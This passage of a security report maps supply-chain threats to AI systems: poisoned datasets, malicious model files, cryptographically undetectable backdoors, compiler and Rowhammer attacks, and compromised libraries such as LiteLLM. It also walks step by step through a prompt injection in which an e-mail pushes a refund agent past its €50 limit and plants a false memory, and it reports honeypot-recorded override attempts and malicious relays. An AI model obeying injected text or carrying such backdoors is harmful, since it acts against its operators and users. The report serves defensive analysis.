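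A developer who recorded a model's hash while the original publisher still held the name can detect a replacement, and one who kept a copy does not need to download the model again. A hash does not help with an invented package, because no legitimate version ever existed. Before installing a package for the first time, the developer has to check who publishes it and how long it has existed.

### Does a website always have an owner?

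One could object that "nobody" is the wrong word for the web, because somebody runs every working website, and that it means "too many to check". The same objection applies to roads, since a public authority usually owns the signs.

Physical objects and web pages usually have owners, but an owner may have little control over what a camera or crawler records. A road authority may not remove a sticker until after a car has passed it. A blogger who allows open comments lets strangers write part of the page. Wikipedia's editors can correct an article but not a snapshot that has already been published. An expired domain has no owner for a time.

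For ordinary web pages, though, "too many to check" is the better description. This matters in practice because site owners can require people to log in, limit how fast they post and remove repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues found the blogging software WordPress on 85.2% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could protect many sites at once, which isn't possible for roadsides. Developers can also remove comments before training or give less weight to pages with open forms.

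Writing "nobody" as the manager of web data also leaves out site owners as possible attackers, though they can poison their own pages. A developer who uses a crawl should therefore enter "many site owners, with no duty to us" as the manager of the data source, and list both those owners and external attackers as people who could tamper with it.

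## Attacks by and through providers of data, models, training software and computing

Most assets in the AIST table have a provider, though some, such as a public road, do not. Anyone who breaks into a provider can tamper with its asset just as a dishonest provider could, and the developer receives the same tampered file either way. A developer can drop a dishonest provider, but an honest one with weak security may be hard to drop if much of the industry depends on it.

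### Datasets: the break-in at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. Nolan (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor is a data provider to these companies in the AIST table's sense of the term.

In March 2026 an intruder got into Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to AI services. A hacking group had put malware into two releases of it. Mercor wrote in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its experts dated 25 June, that the intruder had access between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data, including personal information. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to hold up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. Nolan describes unconfirmed reports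 that the thieves may also have taken customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects.

Mercor was therefore the victim, and the confirmed damage is theft. The letter does not mention altered training data, but Mercor wrote it to people whose personal information was stolen, so the omission is weak evidence that the data was not altered. An intruder who can change files at such a company could also poison a dataset before the company delivers it.

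LiteLLM's maintainers believe that the attack on it began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran on their code before each release. An AI developer with a careful list of providers would have included Mercor, but probably not LiteLLM, and almost certainly not Trivy. Even Mercor seems to have confused LiteLLM with Trivy, since its letter calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which is a better description of Trivy.

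Few organisations can see that far down the chain. The innovation company Plexal and GCSCC, a cybersecurity centre at Oxford University, surveyed 18 participants before a workshop. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 78% of them had a limited or partial view of their organisation's AI supply chain. The sample is tiny, but these people were interested enough in the subject to attend a workshop on it.

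Mercor also lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. But by July the company was in talks that would double its valuation to $20 billion. Customers may therefore be less protected by a vendor's concern for its reputation than they hope.

A provider can also expose its customers to attack without being broken into. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, another supplier of labelled data, had kept thousands of pages of project documents for clients such as Google and Meta in public Google Docs. Anyone with the link could read them and in some cases edit them. The documents included instructions for contractors, and changing those instructions could have changed the labels without any direct edit to the dataset, though there was no sign that anyone had done this.

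### Pre-trained models: malicious files on model hubs

Many of the model files that developers download from hubs such as Hugging Face use pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python runs when it loads the file. Whoever made the file can add an instruction that starts any program they like. The attack happens during loading, before the model has received any input, and the model may work normally afterwards.

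In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained working malicious code. One of them, uploaded by an account called baller423, connected the computer that loaded it to a remote machine, whose operator could then control that computer. The remote machine's address belonged to a South Korean research network, so JFrog suspected that the uploader was a researcher who had gone too far.

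Larger counts exist, but they can include harmless code. By April 2025 Protect AI, which scans the hub for Hugging Face, had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. If each model has its own repository, that is about 3.7% of the repositories. An "issue" can be harmless code that uses a risky function. JFrog estimated in 2025 that more than 96% of the models marked unsafe on the hub were false alarms, and also found 25 malicious models that other scanners had missed. Both companies sell scanning products, and their figures don't measure how many developers loaded a malicious file.

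Attackers can use simple tricks to get malicious models past scanners. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models compressed in an unusual way. The hub's scanner could not open them properly, but Python ran the malicious instructions at the start of each file before it reached the part that made loading fail. New Zealand's NCSC and its partner agencies also warn in their guidance that attackers can hide pieces of malware among a model's weights, which antivirus programs don't usually scan.

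On model hubs, the provider is often the attacker, typically using an anonymous account opened for the attack. A known laboratory that attacked its own users would be a very different case, and none has been publicly confirmed.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Scanning for hidden code does not reveal a backdoor in a model's weights, and the BadNets experiments showed that an accuracy test may not either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that in some cases no efficient test can detect the backdoor.

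In their setting, a customer pays an outside service to train a classifier. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored classifier from one without a backdoor noticeably better than by guessing.

Their first theorem concerns a customer who can only send inputs to the model and read the answers. The malicious trainer starts with an honest classifier h and uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone can check the signature. The trainer adds a step that reads one part of the input x as a message m and another part as its signature σ:

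ĥ(x) = the opposite of h(x) if σ is a valid signature of m, and h(x) otherwise.

With the key, the trainer can slightly change any input to include a valid signature, which reverses the model's decision. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which ĥ and h differ. A person who has seen many inputs that trigger the backdoor still cannot produce a new one. The theorem holds for every training procedure if *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

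A customer with access to the model's code could notice the added step. The second theorem closes that route for a particular kind of model, which uses *random Fourier features*. Such a model computes many numbers of the form

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where the vector g and the number b are random, and training then finds a weight for each of them. An honest trainer draws every g from a normal distribution. The malicious trainer picks a secret direction s and draws each g so that g·s is close to a whole number plus one half, while the collection as a whole still looks normal. Adding s to an input shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every feature changes sign, and the model's decision flips.

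To detect this, a tester would have to distinguish the doctored vectors from normal ones without knowing s, which is a version of the *continuous learning with errors* problem. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard because an efficient solution would also solve certain lattice problems that researchers have been unable to solve efficiently for decades. If they are right, nobody can efficiently find the backdoor, even with all the parameters and the training data. The trainer used the correct data and training program, and tampered only with the random numbers.

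The first theorem applies to any classifier, but only when the customer cannot look inside it. The second covers random Fourier features and, under a separate assumption, a simple type of network with one hidden layer. It does not cover the conventionally trained deep networks that most companies use.

Within those limits, testing a model cannot rule out a backdoor planted by a trainer who knows enough cryptography. Certificates of robustness have the same problem, because a model that looks robust to every efficient test may still have an adversarial example close to each input. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build networks that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves unchanged. A customer can still check how the trainer worked, including where the random numbers came from.

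Two years later, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) offered a partial way out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They asked whether a customer could remove a backdoor without finding it. In the simplest setting, the correct answers follow a linear function f. The customer wants f(x) but does not send x to the model. Instead, the customer picks a random r, asks for the answers at x + r and at r, and subtracts:

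f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x).

Each question sent to the model appears random, so the model never receives an attacker's prepared input in its triggered form. If the model errs on at most 1% of random inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. The customer can repeat the procedure and take the most common result. The defence does not require access to the model's code.

The attack needs a task with a suitable structure. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to linear or polynomial functions, or to functions dominated by a few Fourier components. Recognising pedestrians is not known to be such a task. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends the attack to a wider class of networks, provided the supplier scrambles the network before delivery. A supplier could justify the scrambling as protection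 for its trade secrets.

### Training software: torchtriton, Ultralytics and an intern

The learning mechanism has the longest list of real incidents, probably because ordinary software thieves already know how to attack it.

PyTorch releases an experimental version every night. At the end of 2022, these nightly versions depended on a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch team kept on its own server. The name was unregistered on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and somebody uploaded a malicious package under it. The installation program checked both places and chose the public copy. From 25 to 30 December, people who installed the nightly version on Linux could get the malicious package, which collected system information, login keys and files from the user's home directory and sent them out disguised as domain-name lookups.

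In this case, as with invented package names, an outsider became a provider by registering an unclaimed name. PyTorch did not carry out the attack, and nobody broke into it. The person responsible later apologised and claimed to be a researcher, but demonstrating the weakness did not require copying strangers' private keys.

In December 2024, attackers exploited a weakness in the automated build process of Ultralytics, a popular library for training image-recognition models, and published releases that secretly mined cryptocurrency. The source code on GitHub looked clean because the attackers added the malicious code while the package was being built.

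Neither attack is known to have changed anyone's model. The clearest public case of training sabotage involved an insider. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training, and later sued the intern for eight million yuan. ByteDance said online reports had exaggerated the damage. The AIST table would list the intern as a developer, and more care with suppliers would not have prevented the interference.

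### LiteLLM, twice in one year

The two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026 did more damage and are better documented. Where LiteLLM belongs in the AIST table depends on how it is used. In a finished application, it is part of the system's conventional software, but when a team uses it to call a model that labels examples or marks answers, it is part of data preparation or the learning mechanism.

The first attack came on 24 March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports early findings that attackers had probably obtained a maintainer's credentials through the compromise of Trivy, and that they uploaded two malicious versions straight to PyPI. The malware searched each computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The source code on GitHub was unaffected, as were customers who used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made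 package with fixed versions of all its parts. Other AI tools install LiteLLM automatically, so people who had never heard of it could still receive the malware.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were exposed. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from the first upload at 10:39 UTC, while an NHS Digital alert to British health organisations says PyPI quarantined the packages at 13:38. The security firm Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48, more than an hour after the first upload, which would make 40 minutes too short.

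Estimates of the harm also vary. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that the March releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, reports that Australian police put the total for the whole campaign, which included the LiteLLM attack, at more than 1,000 compromised organisations and 500,000 exposed credentials. The police figure is probably lower because it counts organisations the hackers compromised, while Ofonagoro's includes those they might have reached.

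Investigators blame the campaign on a group called TeamPCP, and the two men now face trial as alleged members. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes the group's method as a cycle. The hackers plant malware in a tool that programmers use. The malware steals credentials from programmers who maintain other tools, and the hackers use them to publish malicious versions of those tools, which then steal credentials from more maintainers.

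After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stricter checks. The second attack went through the new process. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, sets out the steps:

1. On 27 May a LiteLLM employee published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. Colleagues soon removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it.
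2. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform. The platform held an access token, a kind of long-lived password, that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. It gave the attacker control of all the company's code and bypassed the second login check.
3. The attacker ran programs inside private code repositories to extract more secrets, including tokens that belonged to two engineers.
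4. The attacker tried to redirect the release process to a malicious copy of the code. The change needed approval and did not get it, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.
5. A release normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. The attacker requested the release as one engineer and approved it as another.

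The malicious version appeared on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM froze it on PyPI after an hour and 43 minutes and removed the container images after two hours and 40 minutes. Users of the official image had been safe in March, but this time the image was malicious too. It came through the provider's genuine channel, so checking that it came from LiteLLM would have given no protection.

Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Download counts include automated installations and repeats, so the number of victims is probably smaller. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could run. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

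In both attacks, LiteLLM was a victim and a route to other victims. An attacker with the owner's token can do everything the provider can do, so the AIST table's "provider" and "external attacker" then differ only in identity.

### Backdoors from training code and compilers

The LiteLLM attackers wanted passwords, but researchers have worked out how an attacker with the same access to training software could plant a backdoor in every model the software produces.

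*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attacker who can change only the code that computes the loss and never sees the data or the finished model. During training, the altered code copies each batch of examples, adds the trigger to the copies and computes a second loss that measures how well the backdoor works. It then returns a weighted sum of the two losses, adjusting the weights automatically so that the model improves at both its original task and the backdoor task. In one test, a model that counted the people in a photograph learned to identify them when the trigger was present. Inspecting the dataset would not reveal the attack, because the poisoned examples exist only in memory during training.

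Even if the training program is trustworthy, an attacker may be able to add a backdoor after training. Before a model goes into service, a *compiler* usually translates it into fast instructions for a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) inserted a backdoor at this step. The dataset, training code and trained model were all clean, so every check on them passed. The researchers concluded that such a backdoor can be reliably detected only at the stage where the attacker inserts it.

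A malicious model provider can also exploit an ordinary compiler. Compilers reorder arithmetic to save time, which changes results by tiny rounding errors. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, built models in which these errors activate a backdoor. The trigger has no effect until the model is compiled, so a developer who tests the model before then will find it harmless. The attack worked on every triggered input across six models and three commercial compilers, and leading detection programs missed it.

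The AIST table has no row for the compiler. The compiler could count as development software under the learning mechanism, though it often belongs to the company that deploys the model and is used after training. All three attacks are laboratory results, and there is no confirmed case of a criminal using one.

### Computing: neighbours on the same machine

Developers rent much of their computing, and several customers may share one machine. Both the rental company and another customer can attack a developer. The AIST table would have to list the other customer as an external attacker.

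Researchers at the security company Wiz showed in 2024 how one customer could attack others on Replicate, a service that runs models for its users. They uploaded a model package containing their own code, which Replicate ran. The code gave them access to a queue of requests that all customers shared, where they could have read other customers' prompts or changed the answers sent back. Replicate fixed the flaw after Wiz reported it, and neither company knew of any customer who had been attacked.

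Attackers can also exploit the hardware. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells, and a program that rapidly reads certain rows many thousands of times can disturb the charges in a neighboring row. This can change a 0 to a 1, even if that row belongs to someone else. Researchers call this *Rowhammer* and have known about it in ordinary memory since 2014.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to make Rowhammer work on a separate graphics processor, the type of chip that does most machine learning. They assumed that the attacker rents time on the same processor as the victim. They produced eight bit-flips on an Nvidia A6000, and a single flip was enough to cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%.

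Flipping a single bit can greatly change a model's weight because of how computers store numbers. A standard 16-bit floating-point number has five bits for its exponent, and flipping the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, far larger than the other weights in its layer.

Error-correcting memory repairs single bit flips, but owners of this processor have to switch it on, which uses about 6% of the memory and slows some machine-learning work by up to 10%. The team found no flips in two other Nvidia processor models it tested. The attack is also overt sabotage, because a ruined classifier is easy to notice.

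*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025), from George Mason University, describes a subtler attack on ordinary memory, in which changing one bit of a model gives it a backdoor. The backdoor worked on 99.6% of triggered inputs on average, while normal accuracy fell by 0.06 percentage points. The attacker needs to know the model's weights and run a program on the same machine. *GPUBreach* (2026), from the team behind GPUHammer, used bit-flips on a graphics processor to corrupt the tables that keep programs' memory separate, so that an attacker's program could read and change other programs' data. With that access, the attacker no longer needs a bit-flip to land in the right weight.

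### What hardware attestation proves

Cloud companies offer *attestation* to customers who do not want to trust them blindly. The processor's manufacturer puts a secret key in the processor. When the rented machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash together with a fresh random number from the customer. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the expected one.

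A correct attestation result proves that a genuine processor of a certain type loaded exactly the expected software. Combined with encrypted memory, attestation is meant to keep the cloud company from reading or changing the customer's work. It does not prove the quality of what was loaded, because a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model can be hashed in the same way as a clean one.

Attestation could help with the problem that Goldwasser and colleagues raised, which is that no efficient test of a finished model can show that its trainer used honest random numbers. Attestation could show that the trainer ran an agreed program that took its random numbers from an agreed source.

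This holds only as long as the processor's key stays secret. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *TEE.fail*, placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recovered attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems. With such a key, they could produce valid proofs for machines that had no protection, including ones that appeared to run Nvidia's protected mode for graphics processors. The attack requires someone to open the server, and Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will stop physical attacks of this kind. But the cloud company, which the customer wanted to check, keeps the server in its own building and can open it.

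### Cheaper break-ins in late 2026

Until recently, breaking into a provider's systems took skill and patience. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 24 November 2026, warns of what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs in which an AI model plans and carries out an intrusion step by step. Security teams developed them to test their own defences, and criminals have adopted them.

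The UK's cyber agency has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks used for such attacks are cheap to run, partly because capable open models are free to download and illegal resellers offer access to commercial ones. They also work faster and search more thoroughly than a person. The most prominent, Artex, took over an outdated GitLab server in 35 minutes for €2 in a laboratory test by the Dutch cybersecurity agency (YAC News, 2026, *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says*). Companies use GitLab to store and build their software, so a provider's training code could well be on such a server.

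The British agency found no novel weaknesses among those the attackers exploited, and it believes that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The frameworks are also noisy on a network, which helps defenders for now. The techniques have changed less than the effort they require. The agency warns that a forgotten key that might once have escaped notice for years "can be found in minutes". LiteLLM's exposed key remained valid for 136 days before somebody used it. The attacker is unidentified, so the case does not prove that an AI tool was involved, but an exposed key is the type of mistake that such tools can find quickly.

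Cheaper break-ins can change a developer's ranking of attackers. In the delivery company's points calculation, an external attacker who wanted to plant a backdoor in the purchased dataset scored 23, or low feasibility, because 10 of the points stood for a difficult opportunity. If a cheap tool turns "difficult" into "moderate", which is worth 4 points, the total becomes

4 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 17,

which is medium. The dishonest vendor stays at 13. The gap between the two shrinks, and there are far more external attackers than vendors.

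### Malice or break-in?

| Asset | Case | Kind | Provider's role | Entry point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Mercor, 2026 | Real attack | Victim | Malware in LiteLLM |
| Dataset | Scale AI, 2025 | Exposure, no known attack | Careless | Public links to documents |
| Pre-trained model | Malicious files on Hugging Face, 2024–2025 | Real uploads, some perhaps by researchers | Attacker | Code that runs on loading |
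| Learning mechanism | torchtriton, 2022 | Real attack, allegedly research | Target of an impostor | Unregistered package name |
| Learning mechanism | Ultralytics, 2024 | Real attack | Victim | Weakness in the build process |
| Learning mechanism | ByteDance, 2024 | Real sabotage | No outside provider | An intern's own access |
| Conventional software or learning mechanism | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Real attack | Victim | Credentials, probably stolen through Trivy |
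| Conventional software or learning mechanism | LiteLLM, October 2026 | Real attack | Victim | Unrevoked key |
| Computing environment | Replicate, 2024 | Researchers' test | Vulnerable | Another customer's model package |
| Computing environment | GPUHammer, 2025 | Researchers' test | Bystander | Another customer's program |

Attacks involving established providers are mostly break-ins. Outside attackers used Mercor, Ultralytics and LiteLLM as a way in, and none of the cases involves a company that deliberately poisoned data or a model for a paying customer. Malicious providers appear mainly on model hubs, where anyone can become a provider in a few minutes. In the real attacks from outside, the attackers took passwords, personal data or computing time, and nobody has shown that they altered what a model had learned.

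However, the public record over-represents this kind of attack because it is easier to notice. The malware placed in LiteLLM in March 2026 was discovered because a programming mistake made it copy itself until it crashed a computer at the research company FutureSearch, according to Integrity360. The company says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the malware to PyPI. Without the mistake, the malware could have collected passwords for longer. A backdoor in a model's weights does not give itself away by crashing computers or contacting suspicious addresses.

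Data thefts also tend to become public, because thieves advertise stolen data for ransom and companies notify the people affected. When an attacker changes a label in a dataset, the label has no owner who would expect to be notified. Security companies do much of the counting of attacks, and they look for malware that their products can detect.

New Zealand's NCSC and its partners state in their guidance that attackers are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have fallen victim, but they name none of them. If they are right, the public list of cases is missing the attacks that the AIST method was designed to anticipate. The absence of a proven case against a dishonest vendor is therefore only modest evidence that vendors are honest. For the models covered by Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems, even a careful investigation of the finished model might never prove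 that a vendor was dishonest.

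## Language models and agents: new assets and new providers

A language model can do many tasks, unlike the spam filter and the delivery vehicle's camera system, which each do one fixed task. The developer or user chooses the task by describing it in words. An *agent* is a program that calls a language model in a loop, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and feeds the results back to it. Language models and agents both take in text from parties not listed in the 2023 table.

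### Seven more rows

Suppose the delivery company sets up an agent to answer customers' e-mails. The agent's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the application places before every conversation, limits refunds to €50. The agent looks up documents, such as the delivery terms and the customer's earlier messages. It can also call *tools*, which are programs for tasks such as tracking a parcel or paying a refund. The model chooses among them based on their descriptions. To fill in customs forms, the agent uses a *skill*, a ready-made package of instructions and scripts that an employee installed. The agent also keeps notes in a memory for use in later conversations. Customers rate the answers, and the company uses their ratings to train the model further. To save money, the company reaches the model through a *relay*, a service that forwards requests to the model's provider and passes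 the answers back.

The table below extends the one by Kawamoto and colleagues with a row for each of these assets, and does not appear in their paper. External attackers again belong in every row.

| Asset | Who may provide it | Who else could tamper with it | Can "nobody" apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Application developer or system operator | Their staff, the relay | Only if the application has none |
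| Retrieved documents | Operator, customers, website owners | Anyone who can edit or comment on them | Yes, for open web pages that no one effectively controls |
| Tools and their descriptions | Tool supplier or application developer | Anyone whose data the tool returns | Only if the agent has no tools |
| Installable skills | The skill's publisher, through a catalogue | The catalogue's operator, authors of anything the skill loads later | Only if nobody has installed one |
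| Stored memory | The agent, from what it has read | Users, authors of documents, the operator's staff | Yes, because the system makes it itself |
| User feedback used for training | Users | Users with many accounts, the developer's staff | Only if the developer does not train on it |
| Relay service | The relay's operator | Its staff, any further relay behind it | Yes, if the application contacts the model's provider directly |

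Memory is the least familiar case. The agent writes it, but the content comes from people whose messages and documents the agent has read. A customer can therefore supply part of the memory without access to the computer that stores it. A relay has the widest reach, because the system prompt, the documents and the answers all pass through it.

Existing frameworks cover many of the same assets. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) covers threats to tools, memory, retrieved data, the supply chain and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside programs. It sorts threats into 19 attacker objectives and 40 techniques, so a developer can look up how someone might tamper with a tool call but still has to work out who supplies the tool. The security foundation OWASP lists the main risks for language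 models. According to *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), the 2026 edition of that list includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", meaning that a model has more power to act than it needs.

### Prompt injection, step by step

In the spam filter f(x; θ), training fixed the task in the parameters θ, and a spammer sending messages to the trained filter controlled only the input x. A language model receives its task as part of x. The application joins the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the conversation and any documents into one sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for each possible next token.

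Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority. That priority is only a learned tendency, however, and text elsewhere in the sequence can sometimes override it. *Prompt injection* exploits this. An attack on the delivery company's agent could go as follows:

1. A customer writes about a late parcel. One sentence in the e-mail addresses the agent and states that a manager has approved a refund of €500.
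2. The application adds the e-mail to the sequence, after the system prompt with its €50 limit.
3. The model computes a continuation from both. If the sentence has enough influence, the continuation is a call to the refund tool for €500.
4. The application runs the call with the company's own permissions, so the payment system receives a valid request from an authorised program.
5. The agent stores a note that this customer is entitled to large refunds. It reads the note in the next conversation, even if an employee has deleted the e-mail by then.

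Chang and colleagues define *direct* prompt injection as an attacker manipulating the prompt that a user enters. In the indirect form, the injected text comes from something the agent looks up, such as a web page or a tool's reply, and the user may be the victim. A tool's supplier can also put instructions in the tool's description. The model reads the descriptions of all available tools, so this can work even if the agent never calls the supplier's tool.

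Every provider of text is a possible attacker. Someone who sends a spam filter a misleading message can get that message into the inbox, but someone who supplies one document to an agent may be able to trigger any action the agent has a tool for, including actions that affect other people's data. The most dependable control is outside the model. For example, if a refund program itself rejects amounts above €50, text in an e-mail cannot raise that limit.

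### Skills and the scanners that check them

A skill's instructions enter the model's input sequence, and its scripts run on the user's computer, so its publisher can attack through either. The catalogue skills.sh listed more than 1.3 million skills on 18 October 2026. People cannot review that many by hand, and the catalogues rely on automatic scanners.

In *Skill or Threat?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how far the scanners agree. They collected public reports from four scanners on 386 skills that appear both on skills.sh and in a second catalogue, ClawHub. They also ran three open-source scanners on 350 skills that a benchmark labels as malicious, and obtained usable reports from all three for 317 of them. Each scanner has its own risk categories, so they mapped the findings to a common list of mechanisms, such as running code or manipulating dependencies. They then counted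 each mechanism once per skill and checked how many scanners had reported it for that skill.

For the catalogue skills, 618 of 773 pairs (79.9%) appeared in only one scanner's reports, as did 682 of 828 (82.4%) for the malicious skills. The scanners' verdicts could also differ. For example, one skill for sending voice messages puts an access token into a command, and one scanner gave it a blocking verdict while the other three passed it.

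Gao and colleagues had no verified list of what each skill does, so these percentages measure disagreement between scanners and cannot show how many dangers a scanner misses. A finding from only one scanner may be a real danger or a false alarm. Some scanners differ only in labeling. Two reported the same command, which downloads a script and immediately runs it, but one classified it as dependency manipulation and the other as code execution.

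The results for known malicious skills are more worrying. SkillSpector and Caterpillar, two of the three open-source scanners, together reported no identifiable mechanism for 80 of the 317 skills. Adding the third, from Cisco, reduced that number to nine. The benefit of adding a second scanner to a catalogue may therefore depend heavily on which scanner is added.

Gao and colleagues also recorded where the malicious influence came from. It came through the supply chain in 308 of the 317 skills, usually with the skill itself. It could also come from outside content that the agent reads while using the skill, in 80 of them. A language model did part of this labeling, and people had not finished checking it. The figures still suggest that a developer should list the skill's publisher first and then find out what else the skill loads.

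### Model servers open to the internet

A company can avoid relays and outside model services by running an open model on its own server. Many companies use Ollama, a program that by default accepts commands from anyone who can reach the server. A search engine for internet-connected devices finds nearly 20,000 Ollama servers open to the public.

Elzer and colleagues set up four *honeypots*, decoys that record what visitors do, to find out who contacts such servers. The decoys imitated Ollama but ran no model. Two were in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. In the 84 days from 29 June to 20 September 2026, they received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

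About 79% of the requests were only queries for the software version or the available models. Some of these probably came from researchers and search engines. One address sent 63,690 requests to one decoy, more than a fifth of the total, so the number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers.

A much smaller group tried to change what the server provided to its users. The decoys received 121 requests to create a model, from 16 addresses. In 29 of them, the sender gave the new model the name of an existing official one. In another 27, the sender tried to insert a demand for a Bitcoin donation into the model's instructions. One campaign tried to add text to every prompt telling the model to ignore earlier instructions and send user data to an outside address. On a real server, a successful sender would have become the provider of the model or its system prompt, while the owner's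 table of providers would still have listed the owner.

Elzer and colleagues also recorded 172 system prompts that told the model to pose as a more capable one. The purpose may have been resale, since someone who finds an open server could sell access to it under the better model's name. The researchers could not tell from the decoys whether anyone did so.

### Relays that read and change everything

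A relay holds accounts with several model providers. It receives a customer's request, selects an account, forwards the request with that account's key and returns the answer. Encryption protects the connection on each side of the relay, but the relay handles the plain text. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the agent cannot tell whether it has received the provider's exact response or a substitute.

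A dishonest relay can edit a model's answer after the model produces it, so a defence that screens the model's input will miss the change. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) distinguishes this attack from prompt injection and proposes that model providers sign their responses. The damage can be large when the customer is a coding agent, because an altered response may contain commands or file edits. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), such a response can change the developer's code as well as the text the developer reads.

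Some relays attack their customers. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, bought access to 28 relays from online shops and marketplaces and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They sent requests containing credentials planted as bait. One paid relay and eight free ones, about 2% of the sample, inserted malicious code into the responses. Two relays used triggers to avoid detection, such as waiting before attacking or attacking only certain targets. Seventeen touched the planted Amazon cloud credentials, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key the researchers had exposed.

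An honest relay can also send its customers' requests to an attacker, because relays sometimes use leaked keys or forward requests through other, poorly secured relays. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoys to attract such traffic. The decoys handled two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval. The customers probably did not know that the decoys were among their providers.

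*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that had public prices and accepted credit cards or PayPal. The researchers sent the same questions to the relays and to the official services for two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. At the worst relay, Claude Opus 5 answered 40.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% through the official service.

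The difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the sample was not random. Lower accuracy also does not prove that a relay used a cheaper model, because added instructions can have the same effect. Passing the test proves even less about which model a relay used. When Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test detected the substitution in only 4% of the simulations. When they repeated the test on real relays 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model gained or lost a warning.

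For one question, the official service reported 36 input tokens, while one relay reported 4,416. The relay may have added a hidden system prompt of more than 4,000 tokens, or it may have reported a false count. If it added a prompt, its operator is an undisclosed provider of the system prompt. Five relays reported at least this many extra tokens, and Wu and colleagues confirmed that at least one charged for them. Four relays also returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools.

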